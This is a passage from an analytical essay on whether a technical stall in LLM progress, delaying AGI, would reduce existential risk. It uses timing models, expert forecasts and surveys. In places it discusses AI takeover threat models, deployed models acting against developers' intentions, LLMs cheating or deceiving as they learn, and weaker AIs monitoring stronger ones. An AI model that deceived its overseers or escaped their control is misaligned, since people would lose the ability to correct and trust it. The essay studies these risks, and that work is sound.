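Limiting algorithms directly looks no easier. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the history of algorithms that improve with scale as moderate evidence that restricting algorithmic progress would fail without limits on computing power as well. Byrnes asks researchers to keep ideas that could lead to AGI private, as companies in most other industries already do with their own ideas, but he doubts that this would gain much time. He also worries that campaigns aimed only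 at LLMs help people working on their replacement escape criticism, because those people can truthfully say that they don't like LLMs either.

### What would tell the two views apart

Byrnes offers a thought experiment to test his claim about what LLMs lack. Millions of LLMs spend thousands of years in a sealed box, with a virtual world to explore but no new information from people. Humans were in much the same position 30,000 years ago, and they went on to invent writing, science and the modern economy. Byrnes expects the LLMs to produce nothing comparable.

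Nobody can run that experiment, but smaller ones are possible. Shapira suggested removing a body of knowledge from a model's training data and testing whether the model can learn it from scratch. Byrnes guesses that if he spent a year inventing a complicated programming language and kept it off the internet, Claude Code would be worse at using it than he would be. If models started passing tests like these, a stall would look much less likely.

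His claim about safety needs a different test. Developers could measure how often an LLM that keeps learning on the job cheats or deceives people, then let it work for months and measure again. If it became much more capable without becoming less honest, he would be wrong that companies have to choose between capability and honesty. Companies could also compare models that share the same pretraining but have had different amounts of reinforcement learning. That would directly measure the trade-off he describes, and they may already have most of the data.

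Evidence about takeoff is harder to get in advance. If a new kind of system beat LLMs at a few jobs and then improved steadily for several years, Greenblatt's view would look right. But the absence of such a system wouldn't count against Byrnes, because he expects the successor to stay obscure until shortly before it becomes superhuman. If he is right, outside observers might not be able to tell whether a stall would last another 20 years or another six months.

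## Which other dangers grow while AGI is delayed?

While researchers use a delay to prepare for AGI, countries keep their nuclear weapons, biologists learn to make more dangerous viruses, and people misuse the AI they already have. A delay could therefore make AGI safer and still leave humanity less likely to survive.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk, and Toby Ord later renamed the second transition risk. State risk is the danger of staying in a given condition, so it adds up over time. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of an asteroid strike, which is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029. Transition risk is the danger of moving to a new condition, such as a world with AGI. It doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes, so it gives no general reason to hurry or to wait.

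A stall postpones the transition to AGI but prolongs the world's current state. An estimate of humanity's chance of long-term survival therefore has to include the risks of both periods.

### How much other danger would cancel the benefit?

One example from an online discussion supposes that AGI in 2030 would carry a 60% risk of existential disaster and AGI in 2050 a 50% risk. If AGI goes well, it makes any later existential disaster impossible. With AGI in 2030, humanity has a 40% chance of survival. With AGI in 2050, it must first get through the 20 years in between. If other causes have a chance x of ending its prospects in that time, its chance of survival is

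(1 − x) × 0.5.

This equals 40% when x is 20%, or about 1.1% a year. Waiting is worthwhile if the other dangers are smaller than that.

People who are more pessimistic about AI should accept more danger from other causes in exchange for a delay. If the risk from AGI were 99% in 2030 and 90% in 2050, waiting would raise the chance of surviving it from 1% to 10%. Other disasters would cancel that gain only if the chance of one during the wait were 90%.

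To find the best waiting time in general, let r be the transition risk if AGI arrives after t years. Suppose preparation reduces r at a proportional rate of k a year, and other existential dangers run at a rate of h a year. Then

chance of survival = e^(−ht) × (1 − r).

An extra year of waiting reduces the first factor by a proportion h. It also lowers r by kr, which raises the second factor by a proportion k·r/(1 − r). Waiting helps as long as the gain exceeds the loss, so the chance of survival is highest when

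k·r/(1 − r) = h, or equivalently r = h/(h + k).

Suppose AGI would carry a 30% risk of catastrophe today, and preparation reduces that risk by 5% of its current level each year. If other dangers carry a 0.2% risk each year, total risk is lowest if AGI arrives when its own risk has fallen to 0.002/0.052, or 3.8%, which takes about 41 years. If other dangers carry a 1% risk each year, total risk is lowest if AGI arrives when its own risk has fallen to 16.7%, after about 12 years.

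| AGI arrives after | Survival if other dangers run at 0.2% a year | Survival if other dangers run at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 70% | 70% |
| 7 years | 78% | 74% |
| 12 years | 82% | 74% |
| 25 years | 87% | 71% |
| 41 years | 89% | 64% |

The median delays estimated for a stall, from about 2 to 14 years, improve the chance of survival in both columns. If other dangers carry a risk of 1% a year, a delay of more than about 28 years is worse than no delay. If that risk exceeded 2.1% a year, any delay would do harm.

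The gain in the right-hand column is so small that a change of paradigm could cancel it. If the successor to LLMs started with a risk of 38% instead of 30%, the chance of survival after a 12-year stall would fall back to about 70%.

This rule is the core of a 2021 timing model by Binder, which Bostrom summarizes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Gan applies a similar comparison to proposals for slowing AI companies. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, so any value of k is a guess.

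The rule also assumes that a successful AGI would end the other dangers. If it removed only half of them, the other half would remain whenever AGI came, so waiting would add half as much risk. The best wait at 1% a year would then be about 24 years instead of 12.

### Would a delay prolong a dangerous period?

Some economists think that slow technological progress is dangerous in itself. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2020), Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity may be living through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", when people can already destroy their civilization but aren't yet rich enough to spend much on safety. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up more consumption to be safe. In the model, faster growth raises the risk at first but improves humanity's chances in the long run by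 bringing the safer period closer.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) give a simpler argument that doesn't depend on wealth. They suppose that each level of technology carries some yearly danger. Moving through the levels twice as fast halves the time spent at each one, and therefore the total danger. If progress stopped at any level that wasn't perfectly safe, a catastrophe would be certain to happen eventually. Returning to the technology of 1924 might make the world safer for a while, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

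This result applies only loosely to a stall, because it concerns technology as a whole, while a stall delays AGI but lets work on viruses and weapons continue. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also describe a case in which faster progress raises the risk. They multiply the level of dangerous technology by a factor for society's protection, which shrinks as 1/(1 + t)² however the technology grows. If dangerous technology grows in proportion to (1 + t)^0.5, the total danger over all time is finite, so humanity has a chance of surviving. If it grows in proportion to (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

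The effect of delaying AGI depends on where protection mainly comes from. A delay gives laws, institutions and research time to improve and possibly catch up. But it also postpones any protection that only AGI could provide, such as vaccines designed within hours of an outbreak.

The economic argument is also weaker for transition risk. If each dangerous experiment carries the same risk whenever it happens, faster growth only brings that risk forward. If progress becomes more dangerous as it speeds up, the safest growth rate may be finite, but it stays above zero as long as any state risk exists, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". But they compare growth with stagnation, and an economy can keep growing without AGI.

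Critics doubt that wealth would bring safety. Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, objected in remarks quoted under a forum copy of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* that the model treats policy as a single collective decision by humanity. Rival governments don't make policy that way. The philosopher David Thorstad argued, according to *Summary*, a digest of his work, that new technology plausibly drives the worst risks more than consumption does. If so, growing richer would give no strong reason to expect those risks to fall.

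Thorstad (*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, 2022) thinks the idea of a temporary dangerous period is probably false. If he is right, AGI wouldn't end the other dangers, and waiting for it would do less harm than the timing rule implies. Bostrom, by contrast, thinks an aligned superintelligence could help countries avoid war and counter new biological weapons.

### If only people now alive count

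So far, the goal has been humanity's long-term survival, which doesn't depend on preventing ordinary deaths, but those deaths matter a great deal to the people who will die. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have a risky operation now or wait for a surgeon who might be better, knowing that he could die first.

In Bostrom's simplest calculation, people either launch superintelligence now, for the 1,400 years of life he assumes success would bring, or never launch it and keep their remaining 40. Launching raises life expectancy if the chance of disaster, x, satisfies

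(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any risk below 97%. This doesn't show that a 97% risk is acceptable, only that an enormous prize can make a terrible gamble look good on average. If success added just 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

When people can also choose the date of AGI, the yearly chance of dying from any cause replaces h in the timing rule for someone concerned with their own survival. With 40 years left on average, that chance is about 2.5%. If the risk from AGI starts at 30% and falls by 5% a year, any delay does harm once h reaches 2.1%, so this person should want AGI at once. Someone concerned with humanity's survival might want to wait 12 or 41 years. In most of the cases Bostrom considers, the best delay is less than ten years. Very slow safety progress often favors launching sooner, because waiting then lowers the risk very little.

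People would disagree about when AGI should arrive even if they agreed about the risk. The old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy. A seven-year stall that raised humanity's chance of survival from 70% to 78% could still leave an 80-year-old worse off, because they might die before it ended. Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Concern for one's children favors a later date, and concern for one's parents favors an earlier one.

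### How large are the other dangers?

Experts have often estimated the total existential risk this century. Thorstad collects three well-known figures, which convert to yearly rates as follows.

| Estimate | Chance | Approximate yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ord (2020), existential catastrophe within about a century | 1 in 6 | 0.18% |
| Median at a 2008 conference in Oxford, human extinction by 2100 | 19% | 0.23% |
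| Martin Rees (2003), collapse of civilization by 2100 | 50% | 0.7% |

These totals include AI, so they overstate h. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. Removing AI from his total leaves about 7% over the century, or 0.08% a year. With that figure and the same 30% risk from AGI, falling by 5% a year, the best wait is about 60 years. Natural dangers hardly affect the result, because their risk is less than 1 in 870,000 a year, according to an estimate cited by Trammell and Aschenbrenner.

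All these figures are judgments, and some describe different events. Rees's 50% is for a collapse of civilization, which might not be permanent. Ord's 1 in 1,000 is the chance that nuclear war permanently ruins humanity's prospects, and a nuclear war that kills many millions of people is much more likely. Still, the other dangers would have to be more than ten times as large as Ord thinks to reach 1% a year without AI.

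Other dangers could grow during a delay, however. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* names synthetic biology and nanotechnology as dangers that might arrive in that time. Suppose h, the yearly risk from other dangers, starts at 0.1%. The best wait is about 55 years if h stays constant, but only about 20 if it rises by a tenth every year, because by then it has grown more than sixfold. Even on these assumptions, a stall of ordinary length would help, but one that lasted several decades might not.

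The race to AGI also adds to the danger of war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that advances in AI could upset the balance of power and make conflict between great powers more likely. They describe a form of deterrence in which countries sabotage any rival's aggressive bid to dominate through AI. A government that believed AGI was decades away would have less reason to attack a rival's data centers. A stall could therefore lower this part of h, if governments recognized it and weren't already fighting over what LLMs can do.

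### Harm from the AI that already exists

A stall would leave the world with LLMs that are already dangerous in some ways and would probably keep improving. Hacking is the clearest current example. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers use software that directs AI agents through a break-in, and some of it was designed to help organizations test their own defenses. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that they combine this software with cheap open models or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers.

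The agents search thoroughly, learn from failed attempts and cost little to run. But the NCSC had not seen them exploit any new kind of weakness, and said good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks. The attacks are also easy to detect, at least for now.

The models improved again within days. On December 1 the NCSC said that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the government's AI Security Institute, which contains no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC told organizations to expose less of their systems to the internet, and KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency wants them to install security updates within hours.

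Defenders benefit from AI too. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Linux kernel developers fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. But an NCSC technical chief expects attackers to gain more in the short term, because automated defenses aren't yet reliable. A long stall might reverse that advantage by giving organizations years to repair old software.

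In the timing rule, h covers only catastrophes from which people could not recover. A hospital that loses its records, or a city that loses power for a week, can suffer terribly and still rebuild, so neither event belongs in h. The NCSC also judges, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), that AI is unlikely to change attackers' basic goals. Criminals who want a ransom need victims who can pay. Cyberattacks would add to existential risk mainly by leading to something worse, such as a war between nuclear powers. If AI-assisted hacking had a 5% chance per decade of causing such a war, and one such war in a hundred permanently ruined humanity's prospects, the hacking would add only 0.005% a year to h.

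Biological weapons are more worrying because a contagious virus keeps spreading after its release. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that widely available AI virologists would make it easier to cause a catastrophe deliberately. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. An attacker would still need materials and laboratory skill, and very few people want to kill everyone. But a stall would give those few more years to try, with better tools. Developers also can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Of the known misuses of LLMs, this one has the strongest case for being included in h.

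AI systems could also do harm without anyone misusing them. Gan treats running an existing model as a state risk, because the longer a model is in use, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has proposed letting each leading company run an existential risk of up to 1% a month. Gan studies a similar cap for a period of rapid progress that would last about 18 months at full speed. If one company ran that 1% risk every month of a seven-year stall, its cumulative risk would be 1 − e^(−0.84), or 57%. A cap that seems strict for a short transition would therefore be disastrous over a long delay, though today's LLMs are probably nowhere near that dangerous.

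### More developers at the same barrier

A delay also gives other companies and countries time to catch up. Gan cites an AI Futures Project estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. After several years of a stall, many developers could have good chips, skilled staff and models almost as strong as the best ones, though leaders might keep some advantages because a stall doesn't stop every kind of progress.

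When one of them found the missing ability, the others would be in a good position to copy it. The discoverer would then have little time to study its AGI before deploying it, even though Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest during that period.

Fear of rivals can also lead governments to accept more risk than is best for humanity. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan models the United States and China as rivals that speed up investment in AGI even though both acknowledge it could cause a global catastrophe. The timing rule suggests one reason. If the danger to humanity from other causes is 0.2% a year, the world should wait until AGI's risk falls to 3.8%, but a government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction in a war would launch AGI once that risk fell to 16.7%.

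More developers may also mean more chances for something to go wrong. If three of them each built an AGI with an independent 30% risk, and one failure were enough for catastrophe, the total risk would be

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%.

That is too pessimistic if the first successful AGI could protect the world from the others. The risks also wouldn't be fully independent, because developers using similar methods would tend to succeed or fail together. Even so, two careless newcomers could add more risk than a careful leader had removed.

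Cheap open models make newcomers more likely, since a group can start from a strong model without paying to train one. They also let researchers outside the big companies study how models behave and test ways to control them. This research would be less useful if the successor to LLMs worked very differently, but a newcomer could still use open LLMs to write code and run experiments.

These effects could slow the fall in transition risk or reverse it. If preparation cut that risk by 5% a year but the spread of AI development raised it by 2%, a seven-year stall would reduce it from 30% to 24% instead of 21%. If the spread raised it by 5% a year, AGI would be as dangerous at the end of the stall as at the beginning, and the world would have faced seven more years of other dangers.

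## How much should a risk estimate depend on when AGI arrives?

Most of the calculations so far assume that preparation cuts the risk from AGI by a fixed percentage each year, usually 5%, but nobody has measured the real figure. Forecasters can at least say how much their own risk estimates depend on the arrival date. Researchers have often surveyed people about when AGI will arrive and about how likely it is to end in catastrophe, but they have very rarely asked the same person to estimate the risk for several different arrival dates.

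### A poll from 2022

In September 2022, Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, asked readers of the online forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived in each of five periods. He said in *Forecasting thread* (elifland, 2022) that he knew of no earlier survey that had asked this.

The table gives the median of the named answers and counts each person once. Two people each answered from two accounts. One of them gave different figures from each account, so the table uses the average.

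| AGI arrives | People answering | Median risk | Lifland's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 38 | 86% | 65% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 40 | 72% | 60% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 41 | 65% | 55% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 39 | 45% | 50% |
| After 2060 | 40 | 32% | 45% |

The decline also appears among the 31 people who answered all five questions, whose medians were 85%, 75%, 63%, 46% and 34%, so missing answers don't explain it.

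The midpoints of the 2025–2030 and 2040–2060 periods are 22.5 years apart. A fall from 72% to 45% over that time is about 2.1% a year, less than half the lowest rate Nick Bostrom uses for the years before AGI. If that were the true rate, waiting would be worth less than the earlier calculations suggest. For example, with other dangers at 1% a year, under the timing rule AGI should arrive once the risk from it had fallen to 32%, instead of 17%.

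Lifland's own estimates fall more slowly than the medians. He put the overall chance of catastrophe at about 50% and divided the other 50% among three ways of avoiding one. He gave 10 percentage points to alignment turning out to be fairly easy, so that common-sense precautions are enough. He gave another 20 to hard technical work with little help from governments, probably with weaker AIs helping to align stronger ones, and the last 20 to technical work strongly supported by governments and by agreements to slow down.

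He thought the arrival date hardly mattered if alignment was easy. He expected that more time would probably help the technical work, though a later AGI might leave researchers less time with powerful systems. He wasn't sure whether more time would help with coordination. The companies in the lead by then might care less about alignment, but there would probably be more small accidents to serve as warnings. He concluded that the date matters a fair amount but not overwhelmingly, and he called the exercise exploratory.

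Individual answers varied much more than the medians did. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate fell from 95% for AGI before 2025 to 50% for AGI after 2060, and Ryan Greenblatt's fell from 73% to 28%. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who is optimistic about current methods, went from 7% to 4%. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, gave 92% for AGI before 2025 and 87% for AGI between 2040 and 2060. Two participants thought AGI would be more dangerous after 2060 than before 2025, and one of them went from 28% to 63%. Answers for AGI in the 2030s ranged from 3% to 96%, so the estimates depended more on who was answering than on the date.

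Lifland's poll drew about 40 volunteers from forums where people already worry about AI, so they aren't a fair sample of anyone else. They could see one another's answers, and one reader had to ask what Lifland meant by AGI. The poll is also old. It opened two months before ChatGPT came out, when most participants had little experience of a capable chatbot, and the first of its five time periods has since ended without AGI.

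### Newer forecasts

People who consider AI much less dangerous also expect faster progress to raise the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, in May and June 2026. For each of two scenarios, the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

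| Median expert's chance of such a catastrophe | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are risks by a date, so part of the difference could arise just because slow progress postpones AGI. A rough calculation suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. In the rapid scenario AGI exists by 2030, so 10% is approximately the risk given an early AGI. In the slow scenario it might arrive at any time after 2030, or never. If q is the chance that it arrives by 2100 and all the risk comes from AGI, the risk given a late AGI is

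2% / q.

That is 2.5% if q is 80%, and 4% if q is 50%. A late AGI would be as dangerous as an early one only if q were 20%, which is far lower than Toby Ord's range of dates implies. The median expert therefore probably thinks that a late AGI would be safer, perhaps by a factor of two to four. This is a larger proportional effect than in Lifland's poll over a similar period.

The calculation is crude because it treats medians as if they came from one person and leaves out disasters caused by AI short of AGI. The question also excludes a permanent loss of control in which few people die. The Forecasting Research Institute claims only that comparing the scenarios partially identifies the added risk from rapid progress. But optimists and pessimists on the panel both said they expected some effect because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about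 whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before one killed a tenth of humanity.

In an earlier pilot study, METR (2025) worked with the same institute to question 8 people with experience in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. Participants estimated the chances of four extreme events, such as world energy use halving or doubling in a single year. They then repeated the estimates, assuming that AI progress became three times as fast. Without that assumption, the experts' median estimates were above 18% for every event and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%.

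Both groups' risk estimates rose by similar ratios when they assumed faster progress. The superforecasters' estimates still hardly changed in absolute terms, because doubling 0.5% adds only half a percentage point, while doubling 18% adds 18. METR calls the results only suggestive because there were so few participants.

The gap between concerned and skeptical forecasters is larger than any effect of timing in these studies. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to try to find the source of their disagreement. The concerned group put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. A delay that halved the risk would lower those figures to 10% and 0.06%. The first change is large enough to affect what a government should do, but the second probably isn't.

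Very low estimates are also sensitive to the wording of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) cites a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. They gave much lower numbers after seeing the odds of some other unlikely events. We therefore can't infer much from a skeptic's estimate moving from 0.12% to 0.06%.

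### Do AI researchers want slower progress?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports an October 2023 survey of a much larger group, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. It included a simpler question about what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future.

About 35% of respondents preferred slower progress, including 5% who wanted it much slower. Another 38% preferred faster progress, including 16% who wanted it much faster, and 27% preferred the speed at the time. Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. The question therefore fits a stall better than one about a single company or country slowing down, because a technical barrier also holds up every developer. However, the answers reflect views on AI's benefits as well as its risks. A researcher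 could think that slower progress would make a catastrophe less likely and still prefer faster progress for the sake of new medicines.

People can also want slower progress without worrying about catastrophe. Researchers at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. About four in ten said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% said that it should, according to Tech Brew (2025). Those who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to favor speed. But *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports that only 3% of respondents named existential risk when asked an open question about their greatest worry. Malicious use, misinformation and lost jobs were all more common answers.

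O'Donovan and colleagues also object to surveys that ask researchers for the probability of extinction, because such questions treat people as experts on something they may know little about and hide how unsure they are. This objection is fair, and it applies to every number in this debate. But a government still has to make a judgment, because any decision about how fast to prepare relies on some estimate of the danger, even an unwritten one.

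The American public is less divided than the researchers. In February 2026, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% thought it was advancing too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Many of these people would welcome a stall, but their answers aren't evidence that it would make AGI safer.

### Arriving late and being delayed

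Lifland's poll comes closest to the right question, but even a perfect version would not measure the effect of a stall. Lifland asked people to imagine worlds in which AGI arrives late for any reason. Those worlds differ from early-AGI worlds in many ways besides the date, and some of those differences would themselves make AGI safer or more dangerous.

Suppose, for example, that the world is equally likely to be one of two kinds. In the careful kind, governments regulate AI strictly, so AGI has an 80% chance of arriving late, and the risk of catastrophe is 20%. In the careless kind, AGI has only a 20% chance of arriving late, and the risk is 60%. Suppose too that delay doesn't change the risk within either kind, so a careless world is just as dangerous after 20 more years.

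If AGI arrives early, the world is probably careless, and the risk is

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%.

If AGI arrives late, the world is probably careful, and the risk is

0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%.

A forecaster who understood all this would report that late AGI is about half as dangerous as early AGI, even though delay itself has no effect on the risk. Suppose we then learn that LLMs have hit a technical barrier, which was equally likely in either kind of world. AGI will be late, but we have learned nothing about how careful governments are, so the right estimate is 40%, the average of 20% and 60%. The 28% figure for late AGI would be too optimistic here.

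Several real causes of a late AGI could have this effect. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, Lifland and Kokotajlo's group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Their plan relies on a verified agreement between the United States and China and would make research at the largest training centers public. The same month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). If AGI arrives in 2040 because such efforts succeeded, rivals will have learned to cooperate and inspect each other's work, which they may not have learned to do if the delay came from stalled LLMs.

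Forethought identifies a technical cause with the same effect. If every improvement in AI's intelligence is difficult and expensive, AGI will come later, and the takeoff after it will probably be slower too. A slow takeoff gives institutions more warning and lets developers use weaker, trusted AIs to watch stronger ones. This is one of Forethought's main reasons for thinking AI takeover is less likely if AGI comes late, but it doesn't necessarily apply to a stall. AGI could be late because one idea was hard to find, and progress could be very fast once somebody found it, as Steven Byrnes expects.

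AGI could also arrive late for reasons more dangerous than a stall. A war over Taiwan could destroy chip factories and set AI back by years, but the countries that resumed the race afterward would trust each other even less than they do now. Forecasters who have such causes in mind may underestimate how much a peaceful delay could lower risk. The estimates can err in either direction, and nobody has published how much weight respondents to Lifland's poll gave to each cause of delay.

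Forethought's figures for dangers other than AI takeover show how the mix of causes can affect the result. Two people estimated the chance of avoiding both an extreme concentration of power and other global catastrophes over roughly the next century, assuming that AI doesn't take over. They gave estimates for three dates at which AI might fully automate AI research.

| AI research fully automated by the end of | One estimate | The other |
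|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 74% | 79% |
| 2035 | 77% | 84% |
| 2045 | 71% | 76% |

Both thought 2035 was the best of the three dates. They expected a later date to make a coup in the United States less likely but Chinese dominance more likely, and thought power would then be more likely to end up in very few hands. These are guesses about politics, and although a stall would allow some of the same changes, its technical effect on AI doesn't determine them. Forethought says a slightly different model, or the same one on another day, could easily have changed the ranking of dates.

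Comparing different people's answers doesn't isolate the effect of time either. In February 2026, 59 people attending a meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety estimated when AGI would arrive and the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Even a strong correlation might only have shown that people who think AI is powerful expect it to be both early and dangerous.

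The useful question is how changing AGI's arrival date would change the risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* notes that most earlier research tried to predict the arrival date as if it were fixed, and asks instead which date would be best. A poll could similarly ask forecasters to imagine that LLMs fall short for purely technical reasons, that today's companies and governments otherwise carry on as they are, and that a different kind of AI reaches AGI ten years later than LLMs would have. Each forecaster would estimate the risk with and without the stall, and the difference would be their estimate of the stall's effect.

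### Safe, lost and undecided worlds

Without such a poll, we can use a simple model to see what the answer depends on. Nobody knows how hard alignment is or how well companies will behave, so the model includes every possible world, weighted by how likely it is. In some worlds, ordinary effort makes AGI safe whenever it arrives. In others, AGI leads to catastrophe however much time people have, perhaps because developers won't use the safety methods that exist. In the rest, people can make AGI safe if they have enough time to work on it.

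Let L be the share of lost worlds and M the share in which time matters. Suppose that each extra decade is enough to solve half of the remaining M cases. Then the risk after a delay of t years is

L + M × (1/2)^(t/10).

Suppose that 30% of worlds avoid catastrophe whenever AGI arrives, 30% suffer it whenever AGI arrives, and the other 40% avoid it only if AGI arrives late enough. With no delay, the risk is 70%. If each decade of delay saves half of the worlds that a delay could still save, the risk falls to 50% after ten years and 40% after twenty. It can't fall below 30%, however long the delay.

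Solving half the cases in a decade means solving about 6.7% of the remaining cases each year, which is between Bostrom's two rates. He applies his rates to the whole risk, though, so at that speed a 70% risk in his model would fall to 35% in ten years and eventually to almost nothing. The difference comes entirely from the lost worlds, which keep the risk from falling that far.

The successor may also be harder to make safe than LLMs. Suppose the paradigm change moves ten percentage points of probability from the safe worlds to the lost ones, for example because the new system never learned human values from human writing.

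| Length of the stall | Risk if the successor is as safe as LLMs | Risk if ten points move from safe to lost |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 70% | 80% |
| 5 years | 58% | 68% |
| 10 years | 50% | 60% |
| 20 years | 40% | 50% |
| No limit | 30% | 40% |

In the right-hand column, a ten-year stall lowers the risk only from the original 70% to 60%, because roughly the first four years offset the added danger of the successor. If 20 points moved instead of ten, the whole decade would only bring the risk back to 70%. The benefit also shrinks if work on LLMs transfers poorly. If only half of each year's work applied to the successor, ten years would count as five, and the figures for a ten-year stall would be 58% and 68%.

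Two people with the same risk estimate could disagree strongly about whether a stall was good news, because the estimate doesn't show how much of the risk depends on timing. Suppose both put the risk of catastrophe at 70%, and both think a ten-year delay would prevent catastrophe in half of the worlds where timing matters. If one thinks that 65% of worlds are lost regardless and timing matters in only 5%, the delay should lower that person's estimate to 67.5%. If the other thinks that 5% are lost regardless and timing matters in 65%, it should lower theirs to 37.5%.

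The assumption that each decade solves half the remaining cases is only for illustration. It makes the first years of a delay the most valuable. In Lifland's poll, however, the median fell faster at later dates, by about 0.9 points a year between the late 2020s and the mid-2030s and about 1.3 points a year from then until 2050. A growing research field could produce this accelerating decline. The decline could also occur because the worlds in which AGI arrives later are more careful ones, which would have nothing to do with the value of extra time.

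### How each camp's estimate responds

The next table applies the model to three people with very different views, using invented shares to represent each camp. The last column shows the result if the successor turns a third of each person's safe worlds into lost ones, the same proportion as in the example above.

| | Safe | Time matters | Lost | Risk with no delay | After 10 years | After 10 years, with a more dangerous successor |
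|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-certain pessimist | 2% | 8% | 90% | 98% | 94% | 95% |
| Someone in between | 30% | 40% | 30% | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Confident optimist | 93% | 5% | 2% | 7% | 4.5% | 35.5% |

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares belong near the first row. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, they regard superintelligence as almost certain doom and want a treaty of unlimited duration to prevent it. They also seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay in which society creates a team of genetically engineered geniuses to manage the transition. They can consistently want that long delay and expect little from a ten-year stall, because the first of those children would still be in school when the stall ended.

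The worlds these pessimists consider lost are therefore lost only if the delay is no longer than an ordinary stall. Halving the remaining cases each decade also doesn't fit Soares's toy model, in which extra years make no difference until there are enough of them to finish the longest chain of research. Pessimists of this kind can consistently call a ten-year stall nearly useless and a 50-year ban essential. In Bostrom's model, by contrast, a decision-maker who starts with an extremely high risk and expects negligible progress on safety should never launch.

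A delay can't lower a confident optimist's risk estimate by much, because the estimate is already low. In the table, the optimist's estimate falls by about a third, roughly the same proportion as the estimate of the person in between, but this is a drop of only 2.5 points. METR's pilot study also found similar ratios in both groups but very different absolute changes.

The optimist's larger concern should be the change of paradigm, though how much it matters depends on why they are optimistic. Adrià Garriga-Alonso is reassured because pretraining on human writing teaches models what people value. That argument doesn't apply to a system trained another way, so someone who relies on it and also expects a stall needs a new reason for optimism. Gary Marcus's objection, that nobody has explained how a superintelligent machine would kill everyone, applies equally to any kind of AI, so his risk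 estimate could stay the same.

The date matters most to people in between, and Greenblatt's estimates show that the risk can depend heavily on how the time is used. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five levels of effort. At the highest level, strong international cooperation provides ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled takeoff, and Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7%. At the middle level, a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months to work on alignment. At the lowest level, hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort, and he puts the risk at 75%.

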